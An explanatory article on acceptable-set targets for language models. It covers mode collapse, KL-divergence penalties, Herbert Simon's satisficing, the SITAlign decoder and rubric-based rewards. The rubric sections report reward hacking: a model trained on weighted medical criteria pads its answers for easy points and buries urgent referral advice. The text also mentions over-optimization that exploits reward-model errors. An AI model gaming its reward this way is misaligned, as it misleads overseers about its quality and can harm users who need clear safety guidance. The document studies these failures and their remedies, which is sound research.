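# Acceptable-set targets for language models: deciding which responses are good enough and how to sample among them

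## What it means to aim at a set of good responses

An acceptable-set target is a goal for a language model under which every response that meets a stated standard counts as good enough, and the model has to draw on the whole range of such responses. It suits requests that have many good answers, such as those for a story, a gift idea or a shop name, where people often want to see several. By contrast, developers usually train a language model by scoring its responses and adjusting it to maximize the average score. Models trained this way tend to repeat the same few responses even when others are just as good, which researchers call mode collapse.

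### From tokens to responses

A language model writes text in small units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the request and the text so far, then picks one at random according to these probabilities. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, compares this to throwing a dart at a line of length one, cut into pieces whose lengths are the probabilities. The dart lands on the longest piece most often, but not always. A user can also turn off the randomness and always take the most probable token ("greedy decoding"), so that the same request produces the same text each time.

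Multiplying the token probabilities together gives the probability of a whole response. Suppose that a woman who is about to open a bakery asks a model for a name, and that the model has only six possible replies:

- "Rising Loaf", with probability 0.30
- "The Rising Loaf", 0.15
- "Flour & Salt", 0.10
- "Second Oven", 0.05
- "Golden Crust", 0.25
- "The Bakery", 0.15

Two of the six replies begin with "The", which has probability 0.30 as the first token. "Rising" and "Bakery" are equally likely to follow, so each of the two names has probability 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.15. A real model spreads its probability over far more replies than anyone could list, but six are enough to show the arithmetic.

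The probabilities initially come from pre-training, in which the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Meta's Llama 3 was pre-trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026). Aboulalaâ stresses that a high probability after pre-training means a text is typical, not necessarily correct. "Golden Crust" has a high probability because many bakeries have similar names, which also means another shop may already be using it.

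### What training with a reward changes

A freshly pre-trained model is not yet much use as an assistant. If asked for the capital of France, it may continue with more questions about capitals. Lambert (2025) uses this example in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* to explain why developers train the model further, in a series of steps known as post-training. They usually begin by having the model imitate good answers. Then they train it with a reward, a number that indicates how good a response is.

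The number can come from a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human judgement by fitting scores to people's choices between pairs of responses. In the standard formula, the predicted chance that a person prefers response A to response B is 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B)), so if A scores one point higher, the chance is about 73 per cent. For some tasks, a verifier can replace the reward model. It is a test that returns only pass or fail, such as a program that checks a mathematical proof.

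Training then runs in a loop. The model writes several responses to a request, the reward model or verifier scores them, and an algorithm raises the probability of the higher-scoring responses and lowers that of the others. "Base model" means the model before the training step under discussion, so a model that has already learned to follow instructions can be the base model for a later stage.

If the only goal is to maximize the average score, the model should always give the highest-scoring response. Suppose a reward model gives "Rising Loaf" 0.9 and "Flour & Salt" 0.8. Any probability on "Flour & Salt" pulls the average below 0.9, so the optimum is to answer "Rising Loaf" every time, even though the baker might not care about a difference of 0.1 and the reward model may well be wrong about it.

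### The boundary and the sampling rule

An acceptable-set target replaces the ranking with two separate decisions. The first is the boundary, which is the test for whether a response belongs to the set. In the baker's case, a name passes if it isn't already in the town's business register. The register lists Golden Crust and The Bakery, so any of the other four names would do. The second decision is the sampling rule, which sets how the model spreads its probability over the responses inside the boundary, and people who agree on the boundary can still want different sampling rules.

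Four rules are worth computing for the bakery:

- **Always the top-scoring reply.** The model answers "Rising Loaf" every time. This is ordinary reward maximization, and it serves as the point of comparison.
- **The filtered distribution.** The base model's probabilities stay as they are, except that the two taken names drop out and the remaining four scale up to a total of one. Each probability is divided by 0.60, the share of the base model's replies that pass. The same result comes from drawing names from the base model and throwing away those that fail.
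- **Uniform over strings.** Each of the four acceptable names gets one quarter.
- **Uniform over ideas.** "Rising Loaf" and "The Rising Loaf" are one idea in two wordings, so there are three ideas, and each gets one third. The rule does not settle how the two wordings divide their third. The table below keeps the base model's ratio of two to one.

| | Base model | Top-scoring reply | Filtered | Uniform over strings | Uniform over ideas |
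|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rising Loaf | 0.30 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.222 |
| The Rising Loaf | 0.15 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.111 |
| Flour & Salt | 0.10 | 0 | 0.167 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Second Oven | 0.05 | 0 | 0.083 | 0.25 | 0.333 |
| Golden Crust (taken) | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The Bakery (taken) | 0.15 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Share of acceptable replies | 0.60 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Different acceptable ideas in three draws, on average | 1.25 | 1.00 | 1.64 | 2.03 | 2.11 |

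The last two rows show validity, which is the share of outputs that are acceptable, and breadth, which is how much of the acceptable set the outputs cover. All four rules reach 100 per cent validity, but they differ in breadth. A baker who asks three times gets one name under the first rule and, on average, slightly more than two different names under the last. The filtered distribution has less breadth than one might expect from its four names, because three quarters of its probability is on the rising loaf.

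Counting strings also has a weakness: it gives an idea more probability when the idea can be worded in more ways. If the model could also reply "Rising Loaf Bakery", and that name were free too, a uniform rule over strings would give the rising loaf three fifths of the probability instead of one half, though the baker would have gained nothing. Similarly, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) point out in *Measuring Intent Comprehension in LLMs* that "three" and "3" are two strings but one answer to 1 + 2. Uniformity over ideas avoids this problem, but it requires a further judgement about which responses belong in the same functional class, meaning a group so alike that a user who has seen one gains nothing from another.

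### Why a pass/fail reward does not produce breadth

It might seem that a verifier already does the job. It accepts every free name, and it does not rank "Rising Loaf" above "Second Oven". But look at what the average reward measures. With one point for a pass and none for a fail, the average is the total probability on acceptable replies:

average reward = sum of the model's probabilities over all replies that pass

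This is 0.60 for the base model and exactly 1, the maximum, for each of the four rules in the table. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) states as a theorem that every distribution that puts all its probability on correct outputs maximizes the objective, whether it always gives the same correct answer or gives all of them equally often. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) describes the objective as completely flat over this set of distributions. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) describes the objective as the chance that a single sample is correct, which does not depend on how a second sample would differ from the first.

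A flat objective permits a broad model as readily as a narrow one, but in practice training drifts towards the narrow one. Lochab and colleagues trace how this happens in GRPO, an algorithm that draws a batch of responses from the current model and gives every correct response in the batch the same credit. A response that is already common appears more often and so gets more credit in total. In a batch of eight from the bakery's base model, "Rising Loaf" appears 2.4 times on average and "Second Oven" 0.4 times. About two batches in three contain no "Second Oven", and in those batches its probability can only shrink as that of the other names grows. The widening gap makes the next batch even more lopsided. Once a response has become much rarer than one in a batch, it gets practically no credit and cannot recover.

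Lochab and colleagues checked this in a toy setting with three correct outputs, small enough to track every probability exactly. Probability concentrated on whichever correct output was most likely at the start. When all outputs started equally likely, chance differences in the early batches determined which one came to dominate. The experiment demonstrates the mechanism clearly, but it doesn't show how strong the effect is in a full-sized model.

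*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* instead attributes the problem to the objective alone. It argues that maximizing expected reward itself causes collapse onto a few outcomes, and that the common explanations, too little exploration or too weak a penalty on change, are incomplete. On either account, a better verifier will not produce breadth, so a developer who wants it has to put it into the objective.

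### Measuring the distance between distributions

Most attempts to do so use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution P is from another, Q. For each response one takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under P and its probability under Q, and then averages these logarithms over responses drawn from P:

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(y) · log( P(y) / Q(y) )

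The sum is over all responses y, and it is zero if the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. With natural logarithms, the filtered distribution for the bakery is 0.51 from the base model, the uniform rule over strings is 0.71, the uniform rule over ideas is 0.93, and the rule that always answers "Rising Loaf" is 1.20. No distribution confined to the four free names is closer to the base model than the filtered one.

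Unlike an ordinary distance, KL divergence changes when P and Q trade places:

KL(Q ‖ P) = Σ Q(y) · log( Q(y) / P(y) )

The difference is large when one distribution gives zero probability to something the other produces. We can compare two models with the target, which is the filtered distribution. One model always answers "Rising Loaf", and the other is the unchanged base model.

| | KL(model ‖ target), "reverse" | KL(target ‖ model), "forward" |
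|---|---|---|
| Always "Rising Loaf" | 0.69 | infinite |
| Unchanged base model | infinite | 0.51 |

Reverse KL averages over what the model produces. It becomes infinite when the model offers a taken name, but stays modest when the model leaves out three of the four free ones. Forward KL averages over the target, so those omissions make it infinite. This is why reverse KL is usually called "mode seeking" and forward KL "mode covering", the terms Lambert uses. He explains that imitating examples minimizes forward KL, while reinforcement learning minimizes reverse KL. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2025), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame this use of reverse KL for much of the variety that models lose in training with a verifier.

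KL divergence also appears in the training objective itself. Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward, so that the model maximizes

average reward − β · KL(model ‖ base model)

where β is a number that sets the strength of the penalty. Zeng and colleagues give the solution in closed form: the new probability of each response is proportional to its base probability times e^(reward/β). With a pass/fail reward and β = 0.5, every free bakery name gains a factor of about 7.4 relative to the taken ones. The share of acceptable replies rises from 0.60 to 0.92, and "Rising Loaf" remains exactly twice as likely as "The Rising Loaf". As β shrinks towards zero the solution approaches the filtered distribution, so the penalty does break the tie that the pass/fail reward leaves open.

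The KL penalty, however, breaks the tie between equally rewarded responses in favour of the base model's proportions. If the base model produced one good name a hundred times as often as another, the optimal model would do the same. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* makes a related objection to describing the two orders of KL simply as mode-seeking and mass-covering. The reward, the starting model, and the type and strength of the penalty together determine the optimal distribution, and under common settings that distribution is concentrated whichever order of KL is used. Some developers also set the penalty's strength, β, to zero, as Kruszewski and colleagues note, and all distributions over the equally rewarded good responses then score the same again.

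### Which requests suit a set target

Some requests don't have a set of good answers worth sampling across. *Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (Jain, Lanchantin et al., 2025) sorts requests into eight kinds by what would count as a meaningful difference between two responses. Its example of a request with one correct answer is "What is the largest Spanish-speaking country?", where naming a different country would be an error. (Even this answer depends on whether "largest" means population, which gives Mexico, or land area, which gives Argentina.) "Name one Spanish-speaking country" has about twenty correct answers, and a set target suits it well, as it does riddles, stories, gift ideas and open design problems.

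Mathematics problems fall in between. The number of divisors of 196 is fixed, but there are several ways to find it, so the answer should stay the same while the method may vary. For history questions, such as why Isaac Newton is famous, Jain and colleagues allow for different factual perspectives but warn that a model pushed towards variety for its own sake could misrepresent events.

A few requests determine both which responses are acceptable and how often the model should give each one. Someone who asks a model to roll an imaginary die wants each of the six numbers to be equally likely, so a model that always answers "four" has failed, even though four is an acceptable answer.

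## Satisficing, from Herbert Simon to a language model decoder

Economists in the 1950s usually assumed that a rational person knows all the options, can predict the outcome of each, ranks the outcomes consistently and works out which option is best. Herbert Simon, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), saw no evidence that people carry out these computations when a choice is at all complex. He proposed a simpler procedure, in which a person sets a standard and takes an option that meets it. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, trace the notion of satisficing to this paper. In a companion paper of 1956, Simon used the word "satisfice" and described an even simpler chooser, an organism that finds enough to live on without comparing one meal with another. It wanders at random until it sees food, eats, and rests until it is hungry again.

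### Taking the first good enough offer

Simon's main example in 1955 is a person selling a house, who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. The seller sorts prices into two groups, satisfactory and unsatisfactory, and ignores differences within each group. Psychologists call the dividing line an aspiration level. The seller has to accept or reject each offer before seeing the next, and takes the first one that reaches the aspiration level.

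Simon gives two reasons for treating $16,000 and $25,000 as equally satisfactory, even though anyone would rather have $25,000. First, a seller with an offer of $16,000 today often doesn't have one of $25,000 to compare it with, and may never get one. Second, if extra money beyond a certain sum matters little to the seller, treating all prices above that sum as equal is a fair approximation of what the seller wants.

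The procedure can save a lot of work. In the middle of a chess game, there are about 10^24 legal ways to play the next eight moves on each side. A player who looks for a move that leads to a clearly won position, rather than the best move, can ignore nearly all of them. Simon tried this on two positions and had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each.

The same idea also applies to choices with several criteria. Someone comparing two jobs may care about salary, climate, prestige and how pleasant the work is, and have no common unit for adding them up. Under Simon's rule, they set a minimum for each criterion and count a job as satisfactory if it reaches all of them, so they don't have to decide how much salary a better climate is worth.

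The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. A person who finds nothing satisfactory can also widen the search without lowering the standard. Simon calls an organism more persistent the more it relies on widening the search.

In an appendix, he works out where a seller with much better information would set the level. The right acceptance price for any day is the average price the seller can expect after refusing today's offers and choosing well from then on. Suppose that one offer arrives each day, that it is equally likely to be $12,000, $16,000 or $20,000, and that the seller must sell by the third day. The calculation runs backwards:

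- **Day three.** The seller has to take whatever comes, which is $16,000 on average.
- **Day two.** Refusing is worth $16,000, so that is the acceptance price. The seller can expect (20,000 + 16,000 + 16,000) / 3, or about $17,333, from this day on.
- **Day one.** The acceptance price is therefore $17,333, and only an offer of $20,000 is high enough.

This seller accepts the first offer that reaches an aspiration level, but is still maximizing, because the level is calculated to give the highest expected price. That calculation requires the probabilities of all future offers. Simon expects an ordinary seller, without these probabilities, to start with a high price, watch what people offer, and adjust until an acceptable offer arrives.

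### How the search order determines variety

Simon's procedure sets a boundary between satisfactory and unsatisfactory options and a point at which to stop searching. A person's choice among satisfactory options depends on the order of the search, and Simon has no theory of that order. He remarks that if two moves both force checkmate, it is very hard to predict which one a chess player will choose.

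In the bakery example, suppose a program looks for a name that is not in the town's business register and stops at the first one it finds. If it draws names from the base model, its results follow the filtered distribution, and it returns "Rising Loaf" half the time. If it works down the list from the most probable name, it returns "Rising Loaf" every time. If it goes through the names in a random order, it returns each of the four free names a quarter of the time. All three programs satisfice with the same boundary, but they differ in breadth as much as the sampling rules in the bakery table do.

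Adjusting the aspiration level can reduce variety. A language model can write hundreds of names in a minute, so satisfactory ones are easy to find, and under Simon's principle the standard should rise. Suppose the baker first accepts any free name with a reward-model score of at least 0.7, then raises the threshold to 0.85. "Rising Loaf", at 0.9, still qualifies, but "Flour & Salt", at 0.8, does not. Simon points out that rising standards tend to leave nearly a single satisfactory option. That suits a theory meant to predict one choice, but a developer who wants variety has to avoid raising the threshold merely because the model meets it easily.

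### The dispute over knowingly taking less

Philosophers disagree about why stopping at "good enough" would be rational. On one view, the only reason is that it saves effort. Looking for a better offer takes time and may fail, so once the likely gain is too small to justify the time and risk, stopping is the best choice, as it is for the seller with the three-day deadline. Few people object to this kind of satisficing, because it is still maximizing, with the time and risk of searching taken into account.

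Michael Slote defended a bolder view in the 1980s, that a person may turn down an option they know is better. His examples include declining a snack one would enjoy and selling a house for less than one could get. To separate this view from saving effort, Tucker (2016), in *How to think about satisficing*, considers choices in which the person knows every option and how the options rank, including the option of searching longer when that is possible. Ignorance and the burden of searching are then no longer reasons for a lesser choice.

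Critics such as Philip Pettit object that a person in these conditions has no motive to choose the lesser option. Tucker reconstructs the argument with two premises. The first is that if one option is better than another, that is always some reason to choose it. The second is that a person who has a reason to choose an option may turn it down only because some other consideration weighs against it. The conclusion is that nobody may choose the lesser option just because it is good enough.

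Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, raises a related problem for moral theories that judge actions by their outcomes. If any outcome that meets a certain threshold is permissible, a person may intervene to make things worse, as long as the outcome still meets it. For example, if saving ten people from a shipwreck is good enough and a lifeboat crew is about to save twelve, someone may stop the crew after the tenth. Bradley finds this fault in every version of satisficing consequentialism he formulates, and argues that it remains even if people may do less only when doing more would require a personal sacrifice.

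One reply is that many lesser choices do have a motive. Tucker collects four that philosophers widely accept:

- There may be no best option, as when a genie offers any amount of happiness one cares to name.
- A person may put family ahead of a greater benefit to strangers.
- Two goods may have no common measure, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other.
- The best outcome may require violating someone's rights.

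In each case the person can still want as much of the good as possible while something else weighs against it. Tucker calls this "motivated submaximization" and reserves "satisficing" for a person who never wanted more than enough. By this definition, even Slote is not quite defending satisficing, because he holds that people always have some reason to take the best and that not needing it weighs against taking it.

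Tucker rejects the second premise for satisficing in this narrow sense, because some reasons make a choice reasonable without making the alternatives unreasonable. Suppose someone can have a life with 9 million units of well-being or one with 9 million and one. The extra unit is a good reason to choose the larger number, but if 9 million is already a very good life, choosing the smaller number need not be a mistake. Refusing an improvement is wrong below the level of a good life, unless something weighs against it, but above that level a person may accept or refuse it. Tucker adds that choosing the smaller number isn't incoherent either, since someone who wanted at least 9 million units gets that.

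Tucker presents this as a defence against objections and says that a positive argument for satisficing is still missing. The defence also works better for the snack than for the shipwreck, because Tucker's threshold concerns how well the chooser's own life goes. A person may be content with a good life, but the eleventh and twelfth passengers have not agreed to be content with ten survivors.

### When two options are too close to rank

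The critics' argument assumes that one option is better than another, but a reward model may not be able to establish this. If "Rising Loaf" scores 0.9 and "Flour & Salt" scores 0.8, the standard formula for reward models implies that about 52.5 per cent of people prefer "Rising Loaf". If 52.5 per cent of answers favoured one name, it would take about 1,500 comparisons to distinguish that result from chance at the usual 95 per cent level.

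If no one can tell which name is better, a developer who allows both is not knowingly choosing the worse one, so the objection does not apply. Philosophers call this a Buridan's ass case, after the donkey that starves between two equally good piles of hay. The reason for eating from one pile is equally a reason for eating from the other, and Tucker uses this to show that a single reason can justify more than one choice.

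If the baker will see only one name and nothing else matters, however, an estimated 52.5 per cent is still slightly better than 47.5, and the critics are right that a developer needs some reason to choose the lower-scoring name. When a request has many good answers, variety is usually such a reason. A baker who asks three times gains nothing from hearing "Rising Loaf" three times, and by the formula's own prediction almost half of all bakers would have preferred "Flour & Salt". Accepting a small loss in average score for the sake of variety is motivated submaximization, which the critics' second premise allows. An acceptable-set target therefore does not depend on the claim that it is rational to take less for no reason.

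Small differences in score add up, so near-ties do not justify setting the boundary arbitrarily low. Among eleven names scored 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and so on down to −0.1, each is practically indistinguishable from the next, but the top and bottom names are a full point apart, and about 73 per cent of people would prefer the top one. A developer who includes all eleven accepts a loss in quality that people would notice, which is justified only if the added variety is worth more than that loss.

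### SITAlign: one reward to maximize, thresholds for the rest

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's idea to language models that have to satisfy several criteria at once, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. It argues that people often want as much as possible of one thing and only enough of the others. Its method, SITAlign, maximizes a primary reward while keeping each secondary reward above a threshold, whereas the usual approach maximizes a weighted sum of the scores for all the criteria.

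SITAlign is a decoder, a procedure for picking each next token from a model's probabilities. It leaves the model itself unchanged, so a user can set different thresholds for different tasks without retraining. For each candidate token, let Q₁ be the primary score that the finished response can expect if it continues with that token, and let Q₂, Q₃ and so on be the expected secondary scores. At every step, SITAlign aims for the token probabilities that

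maximize: average Q₁ − β · KL(decoder ‖ base model)

subject to: average Q₂ ≥ t₂, average Q₃ ≥ t₃, and so on

where t₂ and t₃ are the thresholds and β is again the strength of the penalty.

To solve a problem of this kind, one gives each threshold a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that acts as a price on falling short. The solution then has a simple form:

new probability ∝ base probability × e^((Q₁ + λ₂Q₂ + λ₃Q₃ + …)/β)

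If the decoder would exceed a threshold anyway, the multiplier is zero and that criterion doesn't affect the choice. Otherwise, the multiplier is just large enough to bring the average up to the threshold. A weighted sum, by contrast, keeps the same weight on harmlessness however harmless the responses already are.

For example, suppose the base model assigns equal probability to two continuations, A and B, and β is 1. A is more helpful than B but much less harmless. The harmlessness threshold is −12, on a scale with a maximum of 0.

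| | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Base probability | Probability with no threshold | Probability with threshold −12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | −21 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.40 |
| B | 1 | −6 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 0.60 |
| Average harmlessness | | | −13.5 | −17.0 | −12.0 |

With no threshold, the decoder favours A, and average harmlessness falls to −17. A multiplier of about 0.094 lowers the probability of A to 0.40 and brings the average to exactly −12. If the threshold had been −18, the unconstrained average would already have met it, and the multiplier would have been zero.

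The exact multipliers and expected scores would take too long to compute while a model is writing, so SITAlign estimates both. In the experiments it works as follows:

1. It takes ten candidate tokens from the base model.
2. For each candidate, it has a baseline model complete the response, and reward models score the result on every criterion.
3. It estimates the multipliers with a formula that approximates the problem by a quadratic curve.
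4. It reweights the ten tokens, draws one, and starts again with the longer text.

*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* also bounds how much these approximations can reduce performance, measured by a combination of the primary reward and the constraints. The bounds are looser when the thresholds or β are larger. Because the multipliers are estimates, the decoder may miss a threshold even on average.

### Where the threshold came from

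The choice of −12 comes from an experiment on harmlessness. The researchers took prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a collection for testing safety, and had Zephyr-7B-β, a small open model, write 20 responses to each. A reward model scored every response for harmlessness from −36 to 0. The researchers divided this range into six equal bins, with the same number of responses in each, and asked GPT-4 whether each response was harmless. The share of harmless responses rose with the score and was over 90 per cent among responses that scored −12 or more.

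*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* concludes that a response only needs to reach the threshold, not maximize the score. The experiment shows that the reward model's scores are informative about harmlessness, and that a developer can use a second judge to set the threshold. But GPT-4 gave only a yes or no, so the experiment couldn't detect whether a response scoring −2 was better than one scoring −12 in ways that users would care about. GPT-4 still judged up to one in ten responses above the threshold harmful, and the true rate could be higher or lower because model judges make errors. Whether that rate is acceptable depends on the use. For a children's tutoring service, a threshold that lets through one harmful response in ten would be far too low.

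### What SITAlign gained

The main experiments compare SITAlign with MOD, a decoder that maximizes a weighted combination of rewards. GPT-4 scored each method's responses from 1 to 10 against those of a baseline model. The measure is the win-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the method's response did at least as well as the baseline's. The researchers set SITAlign's thresholds so that the method would reach a win-tie rate of 50 per cent on the secondary criterion.

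The three tasks called for helpful answers that were harmless enough, helpful answers that were funny enough, and good summaries that were faithful enough to the original text. SITAlign had the higher win-tie rate on the primary criterion in all three. It beat MOD in helpfulness by 22.3 per cent on the harmlessness task and by about 10 per cent on the humour task.

However, MOD scored higher on the secondary criteria, as one would expect if it keeps trading helpfulness for harmlessness after SITAlign has stopped. The comparison shows that stopping at a threshold leaves room to improve on the primary goal, but different weights might also have moved MOD toward that goal, so some of SITAlign's margin may come from the settings rather than the method.

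The researchers also varied the threshold. Raising it increased harmlessness slightly at first, then the win-tie rate levelled off, while helpfulness fell. This supports a threshold better than the experiment with six bins does, because it shows how much helpfulness is lost for further gains in harmlessness. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* leaves open whether thresholds also protect against over-optimization, in which a model learns to exploit a reward model's errors. A similar worry, that satisficing agents may become maximizers, motivated quantilizers, which sample from the top fraction of a trusted distribution.

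### Why SITAlign's thresholds do not define an acceptable set

SITAlign's thresholds apply to averages. In the example with two continuations, the decoder picks A, with a harmlessness of −21, four times out of ten and still meets the threshold of −12 exactly, because B's surplus makes up for A's shortfall. An acceptable-set target would test each response separately and exclude A. The difference matters most for safety, because a very harmless answer to one user doesn't protect another user who gets a dangerous one.

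The method also has no rule for breadth, since it still maximizes the primary reward. Take two continuations that are equally harmless and equally likely under the base model, with helpfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.8. With β at 1, the decoder picks the first about 1.1 times as often as the second. With β at 0.01, it picks the first about 22,000 times as often, although both are as acceptable as before. Any remaining variety comes from the penalty and the base model. The win-tie rate would not reveal a loss of variety, because a decoder that gave the same excellent answer every time could still win every comparison.

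Simon's rule for choosing a job sets a minimum for every criterion, including the most important one. If SITAlign set a threshold on helpfulness too, it would have only the KL penalty left to optimize, and the decoder would stay as close to the base model as the thresholds allowed. If each complete response also had to pass every threshold by itself, the distribution closest to the base model would be the filtered distribution.

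## Rubrics and raters: who draws the boundary

A baker can check a name against the business register, but most requests have no register to consult. Someone has to write down what makes a response good enough, usually as a rubric, a list of criteria that a person or a language model checks one at a time. A model that does the checking is called a judge. For a parent who writes "My baby has a fever", a simple rubric could have seven criteria:

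- **Essential:** the reply tells the parent to take a baby under three months old to a doctor at once.
- **Important (two criteria):** it asks how old the baby is, and it lists warning signs such as trouble breathing.
- **Optional (four criteria):** it covers fluids, light clothing, how to take a temperature, and when to take it again.

These criteria do not form a boundary until someone chooses a rule for combining the seven verdicts into one.

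### Combining the criteria

The strictest rule passes a reply only if it meets every criterion. Another rule gives each criterion a weight and passes a reply if the criteria it meets make up at least a set share of the total weight. A mixed rule makes some criteria mandatory and applies the cut-off only to replies that meet them.

The table applies the three rules to the fever rubric with a cut-off of 0.6. Essential criteria have a weight of 1.0, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used these weights to train a medical model.

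| What the reply contains | Weighted score | Every criterion | Score of 0.6 or more | Essential criterion and 0.6 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven items | 1.00 | pass | pass | pass |
| Everything except the urgent advice | 0.72 | fail | pass | fail |
| The urgent advice and both important items | 0.67 | fail | pass | pass |
| The urgent advice only | 0.28 | fail | fail | fail |

The reply that omits the urgent advice scores higher than the short reply that includes it, so no cut-off on the total score can exclude the dangerous reply and keep the useful one. If the essential criterion weighed more than the other six combined, every reply that met it would outscore every reply that didn't, and a suitable cut-off would exclude all the replies that failed it.

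Requiring every criterion has the opposite fault, because it rejects the useful short reply for not mentioning light clothing. It only works if every item on the list is necessary. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes one way to prune a list. Several models each write a checklist for the same question, and another model merges the lists and keeps the items that most of them support. Each checklist writer must also confirm that a reference answer meets every essential item. If the reference answer fails an item, that item is wrong or unnecessary.

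That check ensures that the boundary includes at least one good answer, but it may still exclude others. If the reference answer to a request for a gift idea happens to suggest something handmade, a carelessly written checklist could require the gift to be handmade and exclude every good gift from a shop.

### Rubrics as scores to maximize

HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, has 5,000 conversations with rubrics written by physicians. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring rule. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful or false content. The judge adds the points for the criteria that apply to a response, divides by the highest possible total, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. There is no pass mark, and a response can offset a harmful statement worth −10 by earning 10 points on other criteria.

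Gunjal and colleagues turned rubrics of this kind into a training reward. A language model wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, and they trained a smaller model with GRPO, the batch-based algorithm described earlier. They compared two ways of computing the reward. In the explicit version, a judge checks each criterion and a formula adds up the weighted results. In the implicit version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives the response one rating from 1 to 10. The implicit version did best overall, scoring up to 31 per cent higher on HealthBench than a model trained on a judge's ratings without a rubric.

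Both versions use the rubric as a score to maximize. With a single criterion, the score is the same as a verifier's pass or fail. With several, only responses that meet every criterion earn the full weighted sum, so a perfectly trained model would follow the strictest of the three rules whenever it could. A model that is still learning will instead earn whichever points are easiest to get.

The source of the rubrics also mattered. On 1,000 held-out HealthBench conversations, a model trained on physician-written rubrics scored 34.8 per cent. Training on model-written rubrics gave 35.9 per cent when the rubrics were based on a reference answer and 32.0 per cent when they were not. A model can therefore write rubrics about as useful as a physician's if it has a good reference answer to work from.

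### What happens when easy criteria pay for hard ones

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports the effects of training Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on a weighted sum of medical rubric criteria. Coverage, the model's score on HealthBench's detailed criteria, rose from 26.6 to 32.1. But appropriateness, its score on separate criteria that physicians wrote and training did not use, fell from 54.1 to 26.0. These criteria include whether an emergency referral is clear.

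In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case, including one that the referral not be buried in text. Before training, the researchers had edited the original model's answers to see which changes would raise the reward. Naming an extra medical item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Paraphrasing alone changed the score by about one point.

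Their remedy, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A response gets a group's points only if it meets every criterion in the group and does not trigger a "failure clause", which names something that spoils the whole stage, such as delaying urgent care. If a group has three criteria and the model meets each of the other two half the time, independently, meeting the third earns the group's points only a quarter of the time. Points still add up across groups, so the rubric is a gate within each group and a score across groups.

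The researchers also tried several variations:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (the untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum of single criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| One group that must hold as a whole | 36.9 | 33.5 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |

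The results show that rewarding each criterion separately is harmful in this setting. They do not show that a strict gate is the best training signal, because partial credit and a single overall score did about as well. All the trained versions scored well below the untrained model on appropriateness, partly because ProRubric's sum across groups still rewards added material. A language model, not a clinician, scored both measures, though two judges who saw no rubric also preferred the untrained model's answers to those of the model trained on the weighted sum.

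The version with one all-or-nothing group is the closest to an acceptable-set boundary, but in about two thirds of its batches every response got the same reward. GRPO learns from differences between responses in the same batch, so it learned nothing from those batches. A developer can avoid this by training with a graded score and using the strict boundary only to decide which finished responses to accept.

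A rubric can produce pass or fail verdicts that don't separate acceptable responses from unacceptable ones. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) trains image generators by showing a judge two images and a rubric, then giving the preferred image a fixed positive reward and the other a fixed negative one. This method penalizes one image even when both are excellent and rewards one even when both are bad.

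### How a judge's errors add up

Judges make mistakes, and requiring every criterion multiplies them. Suppose a rubric has ten criteria, a response meets all of them, and the judge gets each one right 95 per cent of the time, independently. The chance that the response passes is

0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

so the judge rejects two out of five fully acceptable responses. To pass 95 per cent of them, it would have to be right about 99.5 per cent of the time on each criterion. If its errors tend to occur together, the loss is smaller.

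Allowing one failed criterion raises the pass rate for a fully acceptable response to 91 per cent. But a response that actually misses one criterion passes 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent under the strict rule. Passing it may be harmless if the missed criterion is about light clothing, but not if it is the urgent advice.

The share of bad responses among those that pass also depends on how many good ones the model produces to begin with. Suppose that 20 per cent of 1,000 responses are acceptable, and that the judge passes 95 per cent of the acceptable ones and 5 per cent of the rest:

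| | Responses | Passed by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | 200 | 190 |
| Unacceptable | 800 | 40 |
| Total | 1,000 | 230 |

Of the 230 responses that pass, 40 are unacceptable, or about 17 per cent. With the same judge, the figure would be about 3 per cent if 60 per cent of the responses were acceptable, and about 72 per cent if only 2 per cent were. A judge that works well on easy requests can therefore pass mostly bad responses on hard ones. A second check with the same accuracy would reduce the 17 per cent to about 1 per cent, but only if its errors were independent of the first check's errors, and the same model may repeat its mistakes when asked again.

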